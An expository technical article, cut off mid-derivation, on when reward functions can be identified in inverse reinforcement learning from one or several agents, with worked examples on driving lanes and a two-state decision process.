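# Inverse reinforcement learning from several agents with noisy reward weights: when the reward can be identified

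## The problem and its terms

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what reward an agent pursues from a record of its actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL is useful when the goal of a task is hard to write down, or when someone needs to predict what people will do after conditions change. Some researchers also hope to use it to give AI systems human values. The main obstacle is that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Observing several agents adds a complication, because their rewards are rarely identical.

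Suppose a carmaker has recordings of several thousand drivers on the same road and wants to know how much weight they put on speed, comfort and safety. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports an analysis of this kind, with a separate reward for each driver. Most of the drivers cared about limiting the risk of a collision in front or behind, but they differed in how they weighed speed, ride comfort and the trouble they caused to other cars. In the usual design for such models, described in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021), the analyst chooses one list of relevant factors for all drivers in advance, and only the weights vary from person to person. A carmaker that wants one set of weights for a self-driving car then has to ask what the drivers have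 in common, and whether it can be identified from the recordings.

### Rewards, policies and feature expectations

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′|s,a) for moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. An MDP without its reward is called an environment. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

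The discount factor makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that it earns on average,

R(π) = E[ Σₜ γ^t r(sₜ,aₜ) | π ],

where the average runs over the starting state, the transitions and the policy's own randomness. An optimal policy has the highest value available.

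Most of the work on several agents assumes a linear reward. A function φ(s,a) lists d features of a state and action, such as speed, comfort and safety, and a weight vector w says how much each one counts, so that r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a). The weights are the same at every step, which lets them come out of the sum and then out of the average:

R_w(π) = E[ Σₜ γ^t w·φ(sₜ,aₜ) | π ] = w · E[ Σₜ γ^t φ(sₜ,aₜ) | π ] = w·μ(π).

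The vector μ(π) holds the feature expectations of policy π, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature under that policy. The policy's value is w · μ(π), where w is the agent's vector of reward weights. This separates what the agent wants (w) from what its behaviour brings about (μ), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value for every w. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) bases its analysis of many agents on this identity.

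A toy road makes this concrete. The state is the surface, dry or wet, and it stays the same for the whole trip. The action is the choice of lane. With γ = 0.9, keeping to one lane throughout gives these invented feature expectations:

| Surface and lane | Speed | Comfort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, fast lane | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Dry, slow lane | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Wet, fast lane | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Wet, slow lane | 6 | 9 | 8 |

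Ann is a driver with weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). On the dry road the fast lane is worth 6 + 0.8 + 1 = 7.8 to her and the slow lane 3.6 + 1.8 + 1.6 = 7.0, so she drives in the fast lane. Ben, whose weights are (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), gets 9.45 from the fast lane and 6.25 from the slow one, so he also drives in the fast lane, and an observer can't tell the two apart by their behaviour on the dry road.

### The inverse problem

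In the basic inverse problem, we are given the environment and an optimal policy π and must find the reward. For linear rewards, this means finding every w for which w·μ(π) is at least as large as w·μ(π′) for all other policies π′. If a driver chooses the fast lane on the dry road, we learn only that 4 times the weight on speed is at least 5 times the weight on comfort plus 3 times the weight on safety. A large region of weight vectors meets this condition, including w = 0, which gives every lane the same reward.

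*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal control behaviour reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost function. In the 1970s, economists studied related questions. Keeney and Raiffa tried to determine how people rank outcomes in one-off decisions, and Sargent used changes in labour demand over time to study wages. Russell (1998) brought the problem into machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* and noted that it is ill-posed. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. They called the size of that set "degeneracy" and used a heuristic to choose a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies, which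 is not guaranteed to be the agent's own reward.

### Three things one might want to identify

Cao and colleagues split the work into two parts. The first is the statistical problem of estimating the policy from a record of actions. If the driver keeps returning to every state, the share of visits to state s on which the driver chose action a converges to π(a|s). The second is to find which rewards could have produced a policy that is known exactly. Identifiability concerns this second part. A reward is identifiable if unlimited observation would determine it, up to a stated set of harmless changes.

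Whether a change to the reward is harmless depends on what the reward will be used for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) state this generally in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would generate in the limit, and let g(R) be whatever the analyst wants to compute from the reward. The data suffice if f(R) = f(R′) always implies g(R) = g(R′). The rewards that share the same f(R) form the feasible reward set. This set can be very large without causing a problem, as long as g gives the same result for every reward in it.

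Finding **the best policy in the observed environment** requires the least knowledge of the reward. If Ann drives optimally, the carmaker can copy her on the dry road without learning her weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved a related result in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Copying is less attractive when the drivers disagree or make mistakes, because then it may be that none of them follows the policy the carmaker wants.

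Copying demonstrated behavior isn't enough to find **the best policy in new environments**. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track while the car has to work on city streets. Cao and colleagues connect this problem to a criticism by the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when conditions change, so a model fitted to the old rules stops working. In the example of Ann and Ben, the wet road changes Ann's best choice. The fast lane is worth 6.6 to her there and the slow lane 7.0, so she moves to the slow lane. Ben stays in the fast lane, which is worth 9.15 to him, against 6.25 for the slow lane.

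*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) measures such failures by the value lost. The loss in an environment is the best value possible under the true reward minus the true value of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The paper takes the largest loss over a set of environments. Its definition of value also includes a bonus for randomness, which the toy road example leaves out. A carmaker that mistook Ben's weights for Ann's would lose nothing on the dry road and 7.0 − 6.6 = 0.4 on the wet one.

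**The reward itself** is the most demanding target, and it can be identified only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attach rewards to states and call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, whatever the actions, transitions and discount factor. Multiplying a reward by a positive number only changes its units, and adding a constant gives the agent the same extra reward whatever it does, so neither changes which policies are optimal. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) is equivalent to (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which is obtained by subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. Amin and Singh also proved the converse, that behaviourally equivalent rewards always coincide once they are rescaled to have a lowest value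 of 0 and a highest value of 1. Their definition of success makes an exception for agents with a constant reward, for which an algorithm may return any answer because every policy is optimal.

For rewards on states, predicting behaviour correctly in every conceivable environment is equivalent to knowing the reward up to scale and a constant. Predicting it only in the few environments a carmaker cares about requires less. Someone who has seen Ann choose the fast lane in the dry and the slow lane in the wet can predict her choices on both surfaces, even though a wide range of weights, including (0.55, 0.2, 0.25), still fits what she did. Within a single environment, many more changes to the reward leave behaviour the same, including potential shaping, which alters the reward using an arbitrary function of the state.

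Even when the reward is known, the weights w can be recovered only if the features vary separately. If the comfort score were always 0.1 higher than the safety score, moving weight from one to the other would change every reward by the same amount, and we could not tell from a driver's behaviour which of the two the driver valued.

### Three things that "noisy weights" can mean

With many agents, the phrase "noisy weights" can refer to the agents' goals, the way they choose, or the analyst's error. More data affects each of these differently.

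**The agents' true weights differ.** Noothigattu and colleagues write the weights of agent i as

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ,

where w* is a vector common to all the agents and the ηᵢ are independent draws from one distribution. They call such agents like-minded. Ann is not confused in this model. She optimises her own weights perfectly, and the noise is the distance between those weights and w*. Another thousand hours of recordings of Ann would leave that distance exactly as it was. More drivers could help. If the analyst could read off each driver's weights directly and the weight on speed had a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 100 drivers would lie within about 0.01 of the common value. But the analyst sees lanes, and Ann and Ben show how different weights can produce the same lane. Whether a crowd's behaviour reveals w* is therefore a separate question from whether a crowd's weights would.

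The assumption of a common vector fits some populations poorly. Some drivers want the shortest route, while others will go further for better scenery, and an average of their weights might not describe any driver. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) considers such a population and fits separate weights to clusters of trajectories.

**The agents choose imperfectly.** Here Ann's weights stay put but her actions wobble. A common model is the entropy-regularised agent, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Cao and colleagues derive its policy:

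π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ).

Q(s,a) is the reward for action a now plus the discounted value of what follows, and the temperature λ sets how strongly the agent favours randomness. On the toy road, the choice of lane does not affect the future, so only the reward per step matters. When the road is dry, Ann's reward is 0.78 in the fast lane and 0.70 in the slow lane. With λ = 0.1, the odds that she picks the fast lane are exp(0.08/0.1) ≈ 2.2 to 1, so she picks it 69% of the time.

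A short recording may well show her in the slow lane. A long one allows an accurate estimate of the 69%, which is informative because, under this model, how often she lapses depends on how much reward she loses by lapsing. An analyst who knows λ can therefore write an equation for her weights, whereas a flawless driver's choices would give only an inequality.

An analyst who does not know λ cannot distinguish a fickle driver with strong preferences from a steady one with mild preferences, however long the recording. If Ann's weights and λ both double, the odds are exp(0.16/0.2), the same as before. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, describe the same problem in the choice models of transport research, where only the product of a person's taste coefficients and a scale factor enters the probabilities. They also argue that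 attempts to split the random variation across a population into differences of taste and differences of scale are misguided. They attribute a better fit from a model meant to separate the two to its more flexible distributions.

**The analyst's estimates contain error.** Nobody hands over wᵢ. The analyst computes an estimate from a finite record,

ŵᵢ = wᵢ + vᵢ,

and vᵢ would be there even if all the drivers had identical weights. Bonhomme and Denis (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Effects*, study the same structure in labour economics, where the unknowns are the effects of firms or neighbourhoods, and show that the spread of the estimates overstates the spread of the truth. When effects and errors are independent, the variance of the estimates is roughly the sum of the two variances. Suppose that the true weights on speed have variance 0.01 across drivers and the errors have variance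 0.03. The estimates will then have a variance of about 0.04, and the population will look four times as varied as it is. Adding drivers with equally short records makes that wrong figure more precise. Longer records for each driver shrink vᵢ itself, at least for those parts of the weights that the drivers' behaviour can reveal.

More data of the same kind does not help with that last condition. For entropy-regularised agents, Villin and colleagues identify directions in which the weights can change without altering the policy in a given environment, so no number of trajectories from that environment can determine the weights along those directions. Sampling error and ambiguity also make each other worse. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that conditions which guarantee transfer to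 new environments when the learner has the experts' exact policies no longer do so when it has only a finite set of demonstrations.

Recorded behavior can leave out ordinary situations. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) describes fitting reward weights to people who were almost always at cruising speed, for a planner that has to start from rest and slow down for obstacles. A fit to data without low speeds assigns no penalty to standing still. The learned preferences did carry over to pairs of drivers left out of the fit, where the model ranked the driver's actual choice at 0.898 on average, on a scale where 1 is best and 0.5 is chance. But learning a penalty for standing still would require recordings of people pulling away and stopping, not more pairs at cruising speed.

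## What one agent's policy reveals about its reward

Suppose an analyst knows the environment and one agent's exact policy. If the agent always acts optimally, its policy still gives only inequalities that the reward must satisfy. An entropy-regularised agent's policy gives equations, but fewer than there are unknown rewards.

### An agent that always takes a best action

Write π_E for the observed policy. With a linear reward, π_E is optimal if no other policy has a higher value:

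w·(μ(π_E) − μ(π)) ≥ 0 for every policy π.

Each inequality restricts the weight vector to one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The vectors that satisfy every inequality form a convex cone, which means that any positive multiple of one of them, or the sum of any two, also satisfies every inequality. On the dry road, the fast lane scores 0.8 higher than the slow one under Ann's weights and 3.2 higher under Ben's. Under the vector halfway between them it scores 2.0 higher, so that vector explains the choice of the fast lane as well as either driver's own weights do.

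There is one inequality for every policy, which is far too many to check one by one. A theorem of Ng and Russell, which Amin and Singh restate for rewards R attached to states, reduces the number. The policy π_E is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every component.

Here P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, P_π is the same matrix under π_E, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state under π_E. Each row of the condition therefore compares following π_E with taking action a once and then returning to π_E. If no single deviation increases the value, no other policy does better, so |S|(|A| − 1) comparisons are enough to show that π_E is optimal, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

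A constant reward, including zero reward (w = 0), always passes this test. It gives all states the same value, and every row of P_π and of P_a sums to one, so the two sides of each comparison are equal. Since this holds for any policy in any environment, further observation can't rule out a constant reward. An indifferent agent may behave exactly like one with real preferences, which is why Amin and Singh don't require an algorithm to recognise indifference.

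The rest of this section uses a small environment with two states, A and B, and γ = 0.9. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other. Suppose the agent always stays in A and moves from B to A. If the reward depends only on the state, all the inequalities reduce to R(A) ≥ R(B). The values (1, 0), (1000, 0) and (5, 5) for (R(A), R(B)) all satisfy this.

Amin and Singh divide this ambiguity into two parts. They call it representational when the candidates are constant rewards, or versions of one reward in different units or with a different zero point. This part is unavoidable and, in their view, superficial. They call the rest experimental unidentifiability, where the rewards express different preferences but the agent's behaviour in this environment doesn't separate them. In their example, an agent in a grid of squares takes a shortest path to square x from wherever it starts. It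 might be that only x gives reward, or that square y also gives a little and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. The observed policy is optimal under both explanations, and telling them apart requires a different layout of walls. The two-state example with state rewards has only the representational kind, because every non-constant reward with R(A) ≥ R(B) becomes (1, 0) after a change of units and zero point.

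The set of rewards consistent with the policy is much larger when the reward can also depend on the action. Any deterministic policy is optimal for a reward that is 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for every other action, but this reward doesn't explain why the agent chose those actions. Skalse and colleagues describe the whole set for a policy that gives positive probability to every optimal action. Any function Ψ of the state can serve as the value function. The reward for each optimal action must then equal Ψ(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)Ψ(s′), and the reward for any other action can be any number smaller than the same expression for that action. Because the agent never takes these other actions, its behaviour doesn't reveal how much worse they are.

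### An agent that makes cheap mistakes more often than costly ones

An entropy-regularised agent does take inferior actions, so it leaves such a trace. Its choice rule can also be written as

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), where V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ).

V(s) is the value of being in state s, including the bonus for randomness, and Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a)V(s′). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

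r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)V(s′) + V(s).

Any reward that produces π must therefore have this form, with its own value function as V. The theorem of Cao and colleagues supplies the converse. Put any function v of the state in place of V, and the formula gives a reward that produces the same policy and has v as its value function:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)v(s′) + v(s), with v arbitrary.

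To prove it, choose v, build the reward from the formula, and let V be the true value function of that reward. Set g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Substituting the reward into the definition of V leaves

exp g(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp(γ Σ T(s′|s,a)g(s′)).

The right-hand side is an average of terms that are each at most exp(γ max g), so at the state where g is largest, max g ≤ γ max g. Since γ is below 1, max g can't be positive. The same reasoning at the state where g is smallest shows that min g can't be negative. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the agent's policy is π.

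Counting free parameters gives the same answer. The reward consists of |S||A| numbers, but the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent ones because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The remaining |S| free numbers are the values v(s). One of these degrees of freedom is the familiar constant shift, because raising v by c in every state adds (1 − γ)c to every reward.

Now let the agent in the two-state environment be entropy-regularised with λ = 1. It stays in A 80% of the time and stays in B 50% of the time. With v = 0 in both states, the formula gives rewards of −0.22 for staying in A, −1.61 for moving from A, and −0.69 for each action in B. Now take v(A) = 1 and v(B) = 0. This adds

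- 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to staying in A,
- 1 − 0 = 1 to moving from A,
- 0 to staying in B,
- 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 to moving from B.

The policy doesn't change. In A, the immediate reward for moving has risen by 0.9 more than the reward for staying, but staying leads to a state now worth 1 more, which offsets the difference because 1 is worth 0.9 after discounting. In B, the immediate reward for moving has fallen by 0.9, and the discounted future reward has risen by 0.9.

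The agent's action frequencies show the difference in Q between two actions in the same state. They don't show how much of that difference comes from immediate reward and how much from expected future reward, and they give no direct comparison between states.

The equations rule out a constant reward, which an optimal agent's behaviour can never do. An entropy-regularised agent with a constant reward chooses uniformly at random, so that reward can't explain an action chosen 80% of the time. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) complain in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the constant-reward example has given the wrong impression that rewards are never identifiable.

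### Potential shaping and other changes that behaviour hides

Any two rewards in the agent's feasible set differ by u(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)u(s′) for some function u of the state. This is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, usually with the opposite sign. The added amounts telescope, so their discounted total depends only on the starting state. In the example, an agent that stays in A forever collects an extra 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of 1. If it moves to B at once and stays there, it collects 1 and then nothing. If it alternates forever, it collects 1 − 0.81 + 0.81 − …, which also sums to 1. The agent gains v(A) = 1 from A and v(B) = 0 from B whatever it does, so the change gives it no reason to act differently.

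Ng and colleagues made the extra reward depend on the state the agent actually reaches, and in that form it leaves optimal policies unchanged whatever the transitions are. The numbers 0.1, 1, 0 and −0.9 are assigned to pairs of states and actions, so they are harmless only as long as staying and moving lead to the same states as they do now.

Economists had this result before machine learning researchers did. According to Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that two rewards that produce the same choice probabilities, under the same transitions and discount factor, differ only by such a function of the state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to general spaces, over a finite horizon. In that setting, the reward can also change freely on events with probability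 zero under the agent's policy.

Skalse and colleagues ask the same question about other kinds of data. They also let the reward depend on the next state. This adds another invisible change, which they call S′-redistribution: shifting reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Their theorems show the following for a fixed environment and unlimited data.

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
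|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal agent that uses all its best actions | Anything that keeps the same best actions in each state |
| Policy of an entropy-regularised agent | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Trajectories of an entropy-regularised agent | The same, plus any change to transitions out of its reach |
| Total reward of every trajectory from the start | Shaping with a potential of zero in the starting states, plus any change to transitions out of reach |
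| Noisy comparisons between trajectory fragments of any length | Only changes to impossible transitions |

The last row describes a person who repeatedly compares two short fragments of behaviour and tries to choose the one with more reward, making more mistakes when the rewards are close. These comparisons remove the shaping ambiguity because a fragment can be a single step, or no step at all, so the comparison need not include any continuation value. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Noiseless comparisons reveal less because they only show how the fragments rank by reward.

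The number of hidden directions is large when the reward depends on the next state. In the two-state environment, such a reward has 8 numbers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a lower bound of |S||A|(|S| − 1) + |S| − 1 on the dimension of the space of rewards that agree on the value of every policy. Here the bound is 5. Much of this space is trivial because it includes rewards for transitions that never happen.

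*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity choice, notes that adding a constant to the reward is harmless only when something fixes or controls the length of an episode. If a traveller's trip ends on arrival and each minute on the road earns an extra reward of 1, the traveller has a reason to take a longer route.

### Assumptions that shrink the set

To identify the reward up to a constant, an analyst has to determine |S| − 1 of the free numbers. Cao and colleagues show that the analyst can do this using behaviour under a second discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment. With only one policy, the analyst has to assume something about the reward instead.

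The most common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Suppose that in the two-state environment the reward has two parts, a weight w₁ for being in A and a weight w₂ for moving. Staying in A then gives a reward of w₁, moving from A gives w₁ + w₂, staying in B gives 0 and moving from B gives w₂. Setting these equal to the formula for r gives four equations in four unknowns (the two weights and the two values of v). For the agent that stays 80% of the time in A and 50% in B, the only solution is w₁ = 0.55 (the agent likes being in A) and w₂ = −0.69 (it dislikes moving), with no constant left free.

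It works because no combination of these two features is a potential shaping. A feature with the scores 0.1, 1, 0 and −0.9 would be useless, since its weight could take any value without affecting the policy. A good fit doesn't confirm the choice of features, because with two weights and two observed frequencies, you can find a pair of weights to fit any policy that an entropy-regularised agent could have in this environment. The assumption is easier to test when there are many more states than features. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the assumption to a model of a firm's investment with 400 states and three features, and identifies the reward exactly, though from behaviour in two environments.

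A different restriction makes the reward depend on the state alone. Staying in A and moving from A must then pay the same, and the formula turns this into a condition on the log-odds of staying:

λ log(π(stay|A)/π(move|A)) = γ(v(A) − v(B)).

In B the same equation holds with the right-hand side reversed, so the odds of staying in B must be the inverse of the odds of staying in A. An agent that stays 80% of the time in A and 50% in B breaks this rule, so no reward that depends only on the state can explain its policy. If it instead stayed 20% of the time in B, it would satisfy the rule, and the analyst could conclude that the reward is 1.54 higher in A than in B. The data can therefore refute the assumption that reward depends only on the state, unlike the assumption of two features.

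Cao and colleagues work out when a state-only reward, if one exists, is identifiable up to a constant. For deterministic transitions, it must be possible to connect any two states through a chain of pairs, where the agent can choose between the two states in each pair in a single step. If the agent instead has to alternate between two groups of states, adding c to the rewards in one group and subtracting c/γ from those in the other doesn't change the agent's policy.

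Random transitions can remove all information about the reward from an agent's policy. Kim and colleagues imagine an environment where every action leads to a uniformly random state. One state has a reward 10 higher than the others, but the agent can't influence how often it reaches that state, so it acts just as it would with a constant reward.

This matters for adversarial IRL, a popular method that trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from an imitator's. The classifier's score contains a reward on states and a shaping term, which training is meant to separate. Kang shows that perfect training identifies only log π(a|s), which is already known from the policy. Extracting a reward from log π(a|s) requires a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, well-connected states that the data cover, and training that reaches its exact optimum.

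A deadline can also help identify the reward. If the agent makes a fixed number of decisions and its reward stays the same throughout, the way its policy changes as the end approaches gives information about that reward. For example, the agent with weights 0.55 and −0.69 stays 67% of the time in either state at its last decision, when only immediate reward matters. One decision earlier, it stays 77% of the time in A and 55% in B. The log-odds of staying in A are 0.49 higher at the earlier decision. Dividing by γ = 0.9 shows that being in A at the last decision is worth 0.55 more than being in B. This comparison between states, which a stationary policy couldn't provide, fixes all four rewards up to a constant.

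Kim and colleagues call a reward weakly identifiable if the policy determines the differences in total reward between trajectories from the same start, and strongly identifiable if the policy determines each state-action reward up to a constant. They prove that with deterministic transitions and a single starting state, an entropy-regularised agent's reward is always weakly identifiable. It is also strongly identifiable when the possible trajectories are varied enough for their totals to determine the individual rewards. Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions and a known final reward.

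The argument fails if the reward may change over time, because then every time step has its own |S| free numbers. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, assume that the reward changes rarely. Their algorithm starts at the end of the horizon and extends an interval backwards for as long as a single reward can explain the policy. When none can, it starts a new interval. They prove that the algorithm finds the fewest possible changes and runs in polynomial time. Several rewards may achieve that minimum, and the algorithm takes any one of them. A second version looks for the smallest number of features that could generate the changing rewards, without knowing the features in advance.

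#### The economists' normalisation

Dynamic discrete choice is the branch of economics that infers preferences from sequences of decisions. As Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, its usual model assumes that a person makes the single best choice given everything he or she can see, and that the choices look random to the analyst, who sees only part of it. Each action's reward includes a shock that only the person sees. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choice probabilities are exactly those of an entropy-regularised agent. Kang proves the equivalence for shocks with unit scale and mean zero and λ = 1, so it is impossible to tell from records of states and actions which description is right.

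The economists' standard remedy is to fix the reward of one action in every state, usually at zero. Magnac and Thesmar showed that this is enough to identify the rest, and the proof that Kang gives also serves as a recipe. Call the fixed action in state s its anchor, a_s. The ratio of two choice probabilities in a state gives the difference between their Q values. At the anchor the reward drops out, leaving

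V(s) = γ Σ T(s′|s,a_s)V(s′) − λ log π(a_s|s).

Because γ is below 1, this equation has exactly one solution V, which determines the Q values and then all the other rewards. The assumption gives |S| constraints on the reward, one for each free number.

The choice of anchor greatly affects the result. In every row of this table, the agent has the same policy, staying in A with 80% probability and in B with 50% probability.

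| Assumption | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 in both states | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0 | −0.12 | −0.61 | −0.69 | −1.59 |
| Known features | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Staying pays 0 | 0 | −5.62 | 0 | 4.23 |
| Moving pays 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. That is right for fitting the observed policy, but if the anchor's true reward isn't zero, the error also affects the rewards inferred for other actions. Suppose the row for known features gives the true rewards. Setting the reward for staying to zero is then correct in B and off by only 0.55 in A, but it makes the reward for moving off by 5.47 in A and 4.92 in B. The agent can stay in A indefinitely, so an error of 0.55 per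 step becomes an error of 5.47 in the value of A.

None of this affects predictions of what the agent will do in the same environment, but economists often want to predict behaviour in a changed one. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences under very high taxes on new cars and then computed what would happen under lower taxes. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states that its normalisation selects one reward from a class of rewards that fit equally well.

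### Rules that pick one reward from the set

An assumption about the reward, if true, brings the analyst closer to the agent's actual preferences. Many IRL algorithms instead use a rule to choose among rewards that fit the agent's behaviour equally well. They always return a reward, but the behaviour gives no reason to prefer it to the others.

Ng and Russell's maximum-margin rule computes the gap in Q between the observed action and the best alternative in each state. It selects the reward that maximizes the sum of these gaps minus a penalty for large rewards. Amin and Singh tested how close the selected reward comes to the true one. They simulated agents in 100 mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none, and they tried ten penalty sizes. Even with the best combination of maze and penalty, the largest error on any square was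 more than 5, half the largest true reward. The agents were optimal and the analyst knew their policies exactly, so neither noise nor a shortage of data can explain the error.

Maximum-entropy IRL chooses the weights that make the recorded behaviour as likely as possible for an entropy-regularised agent. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* describes how the algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's feature totals match those in the demonstrations. If the features identify the weights, the algorithm finds them. Otherwise, all rewards in the feasible set give the data the same likelihood, and the result depends on where the search starts or on an added penalty.

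Cao and colleagues find that the common version that assigns probabilities to whole trajectories also assumes, in effect, that v is constant, as if the agent cared only about the next step. For the two-state agent, this assumption gives the first row of the table.

Such a reward can still be useful for prediction. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps fitted a route reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. This improvement is good evidence that the reward predicts what travellers want from a route, but much weaker evidence about any single parameter.

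Bayesian IRL starts from a prior distribution over rewards and updates it on the observed behaviour. The update removes rewards that don't fit the behaviour, but it can't change the relative probability of two rewards that produce the same policy, however much data arrives. The usual "uninformative" prior is uniform over all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that in some environments, one policy is optimal for a larger share of those rewards than another, so an analyst who uses this prior favours that policy before seeing any data.

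Lazzati and Metelli wanted to choose a policy for a new environment when no other information narrows the set of feasible rewards. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward works only by luck. Guarding against the worst one can be too cautious, and it requires bounded rewards because otherwise the worst loss is infinite. They prefer to average over the feasible rewards. They limit the value function and how much worse each action is than optimal behaviour, rather than the rewards themselves. Every policy of interest then gets an equal volume of rewards in the observed environment, although this may not hold in other environments.

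The average reward within a policy's share is called its centroid. For an optimal agent, the centroid is 1 for the observed action and 0 for the others in every state the agent visits, which is the reward that explains nothing. For an entropy-regularised agent, it is log π(a|s), up to scale and a constant, as in the v = 0 row of the table.

Averaging over all the explanations therefore results in imitation. Lazzati and Metelli tested their method on grids where the arrow actions had been reversed, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policies largely repeated the expert's actions in the squares where the expert had used them, much like a policy designed to mimic which states the expert visits and which actions it chooses. An expert who pressed "left" to reach something on the left would presumably have switched to "right" on the reversed grids.

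## Agents with the same reward in different environments

If we watch an expert on both an ordinary grid and one with reversed arrows, we can tell whether the expert wants to reach a particular square or just likes pressing a particular arrow. Two agents who share a reward but face different environments provide the same kind of evidence. Cao and colleagues proved that two such agents often suffice to identify the reward up to a constant. Their theorem covers entropy-regularised agents and assumes that the analyst knows each agent's policy, transition probabilities and discount factor, and their shared temperature λ.

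### What a second discount factor adds

A single agent's policy doesn't show how much of its preference for an action comes from immediate reward and how much from the discounted value of what follows. A less patient agent with the same reward gives the future less weight, so comparing their policies helps show how much each part contributes.

In the two-state environment, the agent with γ = 0.9 stays in A 80% of the time and in B 50% of the time. Five different assumptions led to five rewards that all produce this policy. They make different predictions about a second agent with γ = 0.5:

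| Assumption behind the reward | Second agent stays in A | Second agent stays in B |
|---|---|---|
| v = 0 in both states | 80% | 50% |
| v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0 | 71% | 62% |
| Known features | 74% | 59% |
| Staying pays 0 | 97% | 11% |
| Moving pays 0 | 76% | 56% |

The first reward predicts no change at all. It makes every state worth zero, so patience makes no difference.

Suppose the reward from the known features is the true one. The second agent then stays in A 73.5% of the time and in B 59.0% of the time. An analyst who has never heard of the features can still recover the reward from the two policies. Write D₁ for v(A) − v(B) as the first agent values the states, and D₂ for the same difference for the second agent. In state A, the log-odds of staying equal the immediate advantage of staying plus γ times this difference:

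1.386 = [r(A,stay) − r(A,move)] + 0.9D₁

1.021 = [r(A,stay) − r(A,move)] + 0.5D₂

The agents share a reward, so the brackets are equal, and subtracting gives 0.9D₁ − 0.5D₂ = 0.365. Comparing staying in A with staying in B gives another equation. The single-agent formula for the reward becomes r(s,stay) = log π(stay|s) + (1 − γ)v(s), so

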